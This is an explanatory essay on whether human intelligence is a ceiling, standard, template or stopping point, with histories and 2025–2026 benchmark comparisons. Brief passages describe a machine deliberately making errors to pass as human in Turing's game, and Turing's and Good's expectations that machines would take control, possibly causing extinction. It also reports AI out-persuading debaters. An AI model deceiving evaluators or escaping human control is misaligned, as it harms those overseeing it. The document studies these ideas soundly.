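# Is the human brain the endpoint of intelligence?

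## What would it mean for the human brain to be the endpoint of intelligence?

The human brain produces the most versatile intelligence observed so far. People use it to learn languages, prove theorems and run hospitals, and no other animal comes close to that range. For most of history, people had nothing else to compare it with. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have built machines that outperform people at one mental task after another, beginning with arithmetic. Their success has made it an open question whether intelligence ends with the human brain, as was long assumed, or whether the brain is one design among many.

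Calling the human brain the endpoint of intelligence could mean four things. It could mean that the brain is a ceiling, so that no mind can be, or ever will be, substantially more intelligent than a human. It could mean that human cognition is the standard by which people judge other minds, or that the brain is a template that other intelligent systems should copy. It could also mean that the brain is a stopping point in an ethical sense, because people ought not to create minds greater than their own. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. For instance, measuring how much energy a neuron uses might help determine whether there is a ceiling, but it wouldn't help determine whether people ought to stop there.

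### An example of each claim

The claim that the human brain is the endpoint of intelligence requires a reason why nothing could surpass it, beyond the observation that nothing has so far. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described the wish for such a limit when he discussed the "Heads in the Sand" objection to thinking machines, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. He thought this objection came from a desire to show that humans are "necessarily superior" to the rest of creation, because then they could never lose their commanding position. Turing found no reason in the objection why humans must remain superior, and he thought that people drawn to it needed consolation more than refutation.

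In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction between two scales. Humans are highly intelligent relative to other animals, but they may rank quite low on an absolute scale that runs from zero to whatever physics allows. Korteling and colleagues know of no physical law that rules out intelligence above the human level. They assume that intelligence is a matter of information and computation, whatever the material. Someone who rejects that assumption can still defend a ceiling, at least for machines.

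Turing's proposal is an example of the standard. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The machine does well by passing for a person, and Turing saw the drawback. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621, which is a hundred too low. A machine with perfect arithmetic would have to make such errors deliberately to avoid detection, whereas a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once. Turing granted that a machine might therefore do something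 that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He kept the game because success would still be impressive, even if failure proved little.

Engineers who treat the brain as a template copy how it works, whereas Turing's game tests only output. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from filmmaker James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, describes one example. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg first worked out what different regions of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contribute to cognition. He then modeled each region with an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, loosely based on the brain's neurons. Barrat reports that the method had some success in processing speech and motion and in detecting shapes, and that Grossberg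 then looked for ways to link the networks.

Recent political efforts to halt work on superintelligence illustrate the idea of an endpoint as a stopping point. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including AI experts and Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning intellects far beyond human performance in nearly every field. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt such work in the United States until the country had a new federal department to oversee it. Someone could support the bill because they think nobody is yet in a position to control a greater mind, even if they don't think such a mind would be wrong in itself.

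People who campaign for such a ban must think that superintelligence is at least possible. They therefore doubt or reject the claim that human intelligence is a ceiling, but believe that development should stop there. These views are consistent because what engineers can build does not settle what they should build. A person could also consistently believe that human intelligence is the most that nature allows and see no harm in others trying to exceed it. If someone proved that the ceiling exists, a ban would have nothing left to forbid, but the proof would not show that the ban was wrong.

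The brain could also be the standard for measuring intelligence, or the template for building it, without being the ceiling. Horsepower measures engines against horses, but engines can still be stronger than horses. Similarly, a designer might copy the brain because she hopes to run the copy on faster hardware.

### A working definition of intelligence

Whether anything could exceed human intelligence depends on what intelligence is, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. A workable one is the capacity to achieve complex goals in many environments. Korteling and colleagues start from "the capacity to realize complex goals" and allow the goals to be narrow or broad; the breadth of environments makes an intelligence general. Because this definition does not refer to humans, neurons or feelings, evidence could support or undermine the claim that the human brain is the endpoint of intelligence.

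Other definitions give other answers. Korteling and colleagues complain that as machines improve, people keep narrowing "real" intelligence to whatever only humans can still do. They cite a definition of AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. If intelligence itself were defined this way, any task a machine mastered would stop counting as intelligence, and humans would remain the endpoint by definition. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", so on his view achievements alone could not settle the question.

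Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as learning efficiency, meaning how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that needs millions of practice games may be less intelligent than the child it beats. Legg and Hutter instead score an agent by its success across all computable environments, most of which no human will ever meet.

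The working definition is hard to apply because there is no obvious way to combine performance across different goals. Korteling and colleagues point out that a person tying a shoelace processes many millions of signals from the eyes, muscles, tendons and balance organs without feeling any effort. A pocket calculator does sums that no person could do in a lifetime. To judge which is more intelligent overall, we would have to decide how much tying shoelaces matters relative to doing sums. The comparison is easy only when one mind does better at nearly everything, which is why many AI terms refer to breadth of ability.

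### Specialised systems, general systems and what may come after them

A specialised system is built for one kind of task. A chess engine, for example, may defeat every living player but cannot provide a recipe. A general system handles many kinds of task. The most familiar general systems today are large language models with tools. A language model is a neural network whose connections a computer has adjusted, using an enormous quantity of text, until the network predicts well how a passage will continue. Developers then train it further to give useful answers and connect it to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

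Turing observed that questions and answers suit almost any field of human endeavour. The generality of these AI systems similarly comes largely from their use of text, which can express a legal question, a piece of software or a request for a translation. A system that one office uses for all three is no longer well described as "special-purpose", whether or not it is conscious. In 2021 Korteling and colleagues had expected AI systems to remain unconscious machines or special-purpose devices for the foreseeable future.

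Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A score of 70 per cent means little unless we know how people do, so a careful study also reports a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The choice of group can determine whether a machine appears to outperform people. On a medical examination, for example, the same machine might score above a sample of the general public but below practising doctors.

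Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term. It most often means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which makes human ability the standard. Korteling and colleagues prefer to define it as the non-biological capacity to achieve complex goals autonomously and efficiently in a wide range of environments. A machine could meet their definition with a mix of strengths quite unlike ours, and they doubt that it makes much sense to ask when machines will reach "the human level", as though it were a point on a single scale.

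If a superintelligence existed, the human brain would not be the endpoint of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. An altered biological brain could in principle qualify, as could a machine. Bostrom's definition uses human performance as a benchmark but does not imply that it is the upper limit of intelligence.

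### From the ladder of nature to the ultraintelligent machine

The idea that minds form a ranking is much older than computers. Aristotle placed animals above plants because they can move and sense, and among animals he put those that bear live young above those that lay eggs. Later thinkers, especially in the medieval Christian and Islamic worlds, extended this into a ladder of nature, also known as the great chain of being, on which God had given every kind of thing a fixed place. Minerals lay at the bottom, with plants, animals and humans above them.

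On the medieval ladder, humans stood above all other creatures with bodies but below the angels, who were pure spirit, and God. People who accepted this ranking took for granted that greater minds than ours existed. Humans are at the top only if the ranking leaves out the angels and God, as a purely biological one does.

In the late 1830s Charles Darwin described living things in his private notes as "a tree, irregularly branched", with some buds dying as new ones form. On such a tree, humans are one branch tip among many, like every other living species. Darwin did not give up the idea of progress all at once, since in the same notes he wrote that simple forms cannot help becoming more complicated. He also remarked that it is "difficult for man to be unprejudiced about self". By 1871 he was arguing in print that the mental powers of humans and other animals do not differ fundamentally in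 kind. The tree removed the reason for thinking that evolution was directed toward humans, but it left open whether any intelligence will ever exceed ours.

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate people well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly. In the same paper he allowed that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines "cleverer again, and so on", which is hard to reconcile with an upper limit on intelligence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about machine intelligence, quotes him as expecting in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage the machines would take control.

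In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea of a mind beyond ours its classic form. In a passage that Barrat reprints, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design machines better than itself. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

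Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, though his argument doesn't establish that. A machine that designs better than we do will produce some improvement, but each further improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the process could then level off. The argument does show why Good saw no special barrier at the human level. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

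Although Good rejected the brain as a ceiling on intelligence, he had some trust in it as a template. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought people would probably model it on themselves. Other machines would create the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those later machines would follow.

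In 1965, Good was also far from wanting to stop at the human brain. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, at eighty-two, he wrote a biographical note in the third person, which Barrat later found among his papers. Good now suspected that the word "survival" in that claim should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. He still believed that machines could surpass the brain, but he had changed his mind about what would happen to us when they did. Even then, he did not say that nobody should build one.

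## Which tasks do engineered systems do better than people, and which worse?

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, and no system does that in late 2026. Specialised systems overtook the best humans at chess and Go years ago. General systems now solve mathematics problems that would take a researcher days, and in text conversations they change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. But in recent tests they failed to finish most long office tasks and made little progress on open research questions. Robots have also been slow to learn ordinary housework.

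Some of these results come from outside researchers who ran the tests themselves, and others come from the companies that sell the systems. The human side of the comparison also varies, from a world champion to 132 members of the public whom researchers recruited online.

### Chess, Go and protein structure

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games, after losing to him the year before. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and rated them with rules that its engineers and their grandmaster advisers had tuned. This method did not work for Go, where players have far more legal moves and it is hard to judge who is ahead. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players,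 by four games to one. The following year its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Chess programs that run on a phone can now beat any grandmaster.

Go programs generally outplay people, but in 2022 researchers found a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest. Using a program trained to search for such weaknesses, they found that KataGo often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly encircling one of its groups of stones, a danger that a reasonably experienced human player would have seen. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used this method to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

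Predicting the structure of proteins is a scientific task that engineered systems do better than unaided people. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, based on how much of the chain lies close to its measured position. Nobody can work out a structure that accurately by thinking about the sequence, so the relevant comparison is with laboratory methods, and scientists in the field treat a score of about 90 as comparable to those. The assessors did not know which team had made which prediction, so this was a stricter check than most AI results receive. By 2022 DeepMind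 had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good test for general systems because experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right. Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. These figures describe the effort required, not how a group of people scored on the test.

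Tier 4 holds the hardest problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a score of 38 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish between strong systems. Epoch had revised the benchmark in June to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems, so scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

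Epoch ran the GPT-5.4 test itself, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. If that access had inflated the score, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. It solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had kept back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 per cent of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4, but it isn't direct evidence about later models.

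Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied all of them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones as the most difficult and interesting. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3 per cent.

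Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists a much higher number, 17 of the 68, as solved with or without AI by 29 October 2026. It credits many of these solutions to a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 are not a benchmark score, because some solutions came from people or used far more resources than the rules allow. Still, mathematicians had left all 68 problems open, and Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The human record may understate what mathematicians can do, since they divide their attention among many questions and may never have worked hard on some of these.

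Computer-checked proofs still need human judgement. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and decide whether the result mattered. None of the ten had been peer reviewed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the executive deleted it. Bloom was much more impressed by the 2026 results, which he described as "big news".

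Epoch AI, which doesn't sell AI models, also thinks the achievement is real. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) credits AI with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, including work on Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Most mathematicians who use these systems appear to use them as assistants. Epoch's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, but only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

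### Persuasion and forecasting

No computer can check whether an argument is persuasive, so researchers have to measure its effect on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had chatted about something unrelated to politics. They worked at universities and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than for an AI developer.

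| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best of them could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made about 54 per cent more factual claims after the coaching, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

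The coached debaters caught up with the AI only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. So the AI's advantage seems to come from producing more material in the time available, and there is no sign that it argued better than the debaters sentence for sentence.

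In another experiment, AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Most of this influence had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiments also covered only text conversations between strangers, so a canvasser on a doorstep might do better.

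The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the probabilities that people and models give to future events. Its measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Several models did better than the median member of the public. In a Metaculus forecasting tournament that summer, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants.

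The institute extrapolated from its own data that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of late 2025 to early 2028. The scores show that the best human forecasters were ahead in 2025, but developers have replaced the 2025 models several times since, so the gap may have closed.

### Long software tasks

Strength in mathematics does not fully carry over even to programming. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities and set a record on its mathematics index, but Epoch found that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

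The best-known measure of progress in software comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long the successful attempts take, and then runs an AI system on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR says that systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours.

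To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher value of a means a more capable system, and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When a equals b log t, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so that value of t is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

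*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR later put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", according to The Decoder. METR has too few tasks of that length to be more exact, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

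The measure also has problems at shorter task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth on METR's chart.

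METR also cautions against reading the horizon as the length of job that a system can take over. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. The professionals who set the human times average about five years' experience but are new to each project, so they probably take longer than an employee who knows it. In METR's studies, systems did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

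OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of steps, completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart suggest they can manage tasks 33 to 41 times as long.

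Part of that gap comes from how each side counts human time. An expert who knows the code may finish in minutes what takes one of METR's contractors hours, and Naam accepts that this could account for up to a factor of ten. The rest of the gap suggests that real tasks contain difficulties that METR's tasks lack. The company figures aren't independent, but a developer has little reason to understate how useful its agents are.

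### Office work and open research

Researchers have also tested systems on ordinary computer work, such as filling in forms, editing files and moving information between programs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on an older benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers have reported scores above the human level. Computer science students set the human baseline of about 72 per cent on the original OSWorld, where a typical task took a person only about two minutes.

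Longer tasks gave very different results. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to submit an expense claim by reading the right amount off messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and asking the user about an inconsistency. A new email arrives partway through and changes what is needed. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It scored 54.8 per cent when partly finished work counted, though some tasks, such as the expense claim, are only useful when finished.

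Yuan and colleagues found that the systems could operate the programs well enough but failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. The systems often struggled with tasks that people found easy. The comparison favours people somewhat, because two human annotators worked through every task during testing and the team dropped any that remained infeasible or ambiguous. The results date from June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

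A newer test suggests that the weakness remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. When GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November 2026, OpenAI said that it had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). This is consistent with Hong's result, because OpenAI compared its model with a competitor's, not with a person.

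Research is harder to test, since nobody knows in advance what a good answer would look like. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, addressed this by using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders might have favoured their own approach, though they knew better than any outside reviewer what progress would involve.

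In November 2026 METR updated its chart and reported a similar weakness (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

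### Physical skill and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing and walking feel easy because the brain does the work without our noticing, as with the shoelace in Korteling and colleagues' example, while arithmetic feels hard because we are poorly equipped for it. Arithmetic need not be hard for a machine, which doesn't share our evolutionary history.

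Results from robotics largely support him. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a table tennis robot against 29 people of varying skill. It won every match against beginners and 55 per cent against intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced players. Housework has proved harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained programs to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored only about 26 per cent, with credit for partial success. People had supplied the training examples by operating the same simulated robot by remote control, so its body was capable of the work. Robotics is advancing quickly, so these results may understate what robots can do in late 2026.

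Driving fits the paradox less well, because it depends on perception and quick reactions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The figure is the company's own, although the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Conversation is also an awkward case. Children learn to talk without being taught, so by Moravec's reasoning talking should be hard for machines, but language is what general systems handle best.

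Moravec's paradox also does not predict the failures in office work and research. Choosing a promising research question is slow, deliberate and difficult for people, so on Moravec's account it should be among the easier things to automate. A better explanation may be how easily a computer can check the result. Developers improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Newsroom America reports that this has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but that it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Chess and Go are also easy to score, but housework is harder, and there are far fewer recorded examples for training robots than there is text for training language models.

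How easily a computer can check the results of a task also only partly explains how well AI does it. Persuasion is hard to score automatically, yet AI does it better than people, largely because it can write so fast. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A computer can test code, so the low figure must have another cause, perhaps the amount of background knowledge that writing this code requires.

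## Does better performance show greater intelligence?

A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent. It is more tempting to infer greater intelligence when GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but the inference requires the same assumptions in both cases. The scores must reflect what the machine and the person can do, not just the conditions of the test. The skill must come from intelligence rather than from vast amounts of practice or knowledge that a programmer put in. Success at this task must also tell us something about other tasks. Finally, it must be clear who or what took the test, which is hard to settle when a machine depends on other software and a person could have used a notebook.

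### Skill and learning efficiency

In people, success at one task is reasonable evidence of wider ability, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that she can also use elsewhere. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this reasoning fails for machines. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a given task, such as chess, and the program may be useless for anything else. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares having a skill to travelling on existing roads, and intelligence to building new ones.

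This is why Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples don't provide. It is zero if the solution that works best on the examples also works on the test, and it approaches one if the examples give almost no information about the test. Prior knowledge is what the learner already has that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures all of these by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the required result. There is no general way to calculate that length, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a particular mind.

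Suppose two learners reach the same score on the same test, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. Assume that their skill is 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, each hour supplies one unit of relevant information, and neither learner knew anything beforehand. The fast learner's intelligence is then 0.5/10, or 0.05, and the slow learner's is 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. The fast learner is a thousand times as intelligent on this task, even though their scores are the same.

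Now suppose the fast learner began with 990 units of relevant knowledge, as a Spanish speaker has a head start in Portuguese. Her total becomes 1,000 and her lead shrinks to a factor of ten. If she began with 9,990 units, the two learners would be equal. If the test repeats the practice questions, generalisation difficulty is zero and neither learner has shown any intelligence. An employer, who pays for skill, might reasonably ignore all of this and hire whoever does the job.

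Hours are a convenient unit but a misleading one for machines, which can practise on thousands of processors at once. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that needed 45,000 years of game time to beat strong human players at the video game Dota 2, whereas professionals spend a few years at most. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes a similar case, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which began by imitating 971,000 games of StarCraft II played by people. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play. These are old systems that each learned a single game, so the contrast may not hold for a general system given a new game today.

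### How much language a child and a model receive

People most often compare the learning efficiency of humans and general systems on language. Estimates of how many words children hear are usually based on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who made day-long recordings in American homes. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Its organisers use the study to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve.

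The leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a language model divides text. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or at least 300,000 times what the child hears. The models also learned 119 languages and dialects, computer code and a lot of science, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. But if the text were divided equally among the languages, each share would still be about 2,700 times the child's total.

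Models probably use much of that text to learn about the world. The winning models in the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, learned from no more than 100 million words. On the contest's tests, many of which concerned grammar, they still outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, partly because they went over the same text many times. A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, although it can't yet learn to converse like a twelve-year-old from them.

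Defenders of the machines can point out that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain. But in Chollet's formula, prior knowledge is what the learner starts with, however long it took to produce. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each could hold at most about 775 megabytes. Qwen3's training text, at roughly four bytes per token, is nearly 200,000 times as large. The brain also has far too many connections for genes to specify one by one, and no child inherits the vocabulary of English. Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly a good way of learning.

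Still, a few megabytes of well-chosen instructions might greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs, and nobody knows how to measure that reduction. The raw ratio of words therefore exaggerates how much better the child is at learning. But the machine benefits from evolution too, because people with evolved brains wrote most of its training text and had already sorted the world into the concepts that the text uses.

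The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that words are only part of a child's data. He has estimated that by the age of four a child has taken in about 50 times as much raw information through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 received in text. Kucherov, Dolgikh and Podelskyi (2026), in *Learning under constraints*, count only important sights and arrive at a very different figure. They assume, rather than measure, about 100 a day, or 10,000 in the first 100 days. The two estimates therefore mostly show how much depends on what one counts as experience. Children born blind learn to talk well, at close to the usual ages, so vision cannot be essential to learning language.

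In a later comment reproduced in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, Chollet describes intelligence as the ability to handle situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared you for. On this view, language is a poor test of intelligence, because children may be born prepared to learn it and models have been trained on vast amounts of text. A better test would use problems that are new to both.

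### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, released such a test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover which object it controls, what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. The games use no language and rely only on "core knowledge", the basic grasp of things such as objects and space that people have at birth or acquire very early. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

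A system's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a larger number, a, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

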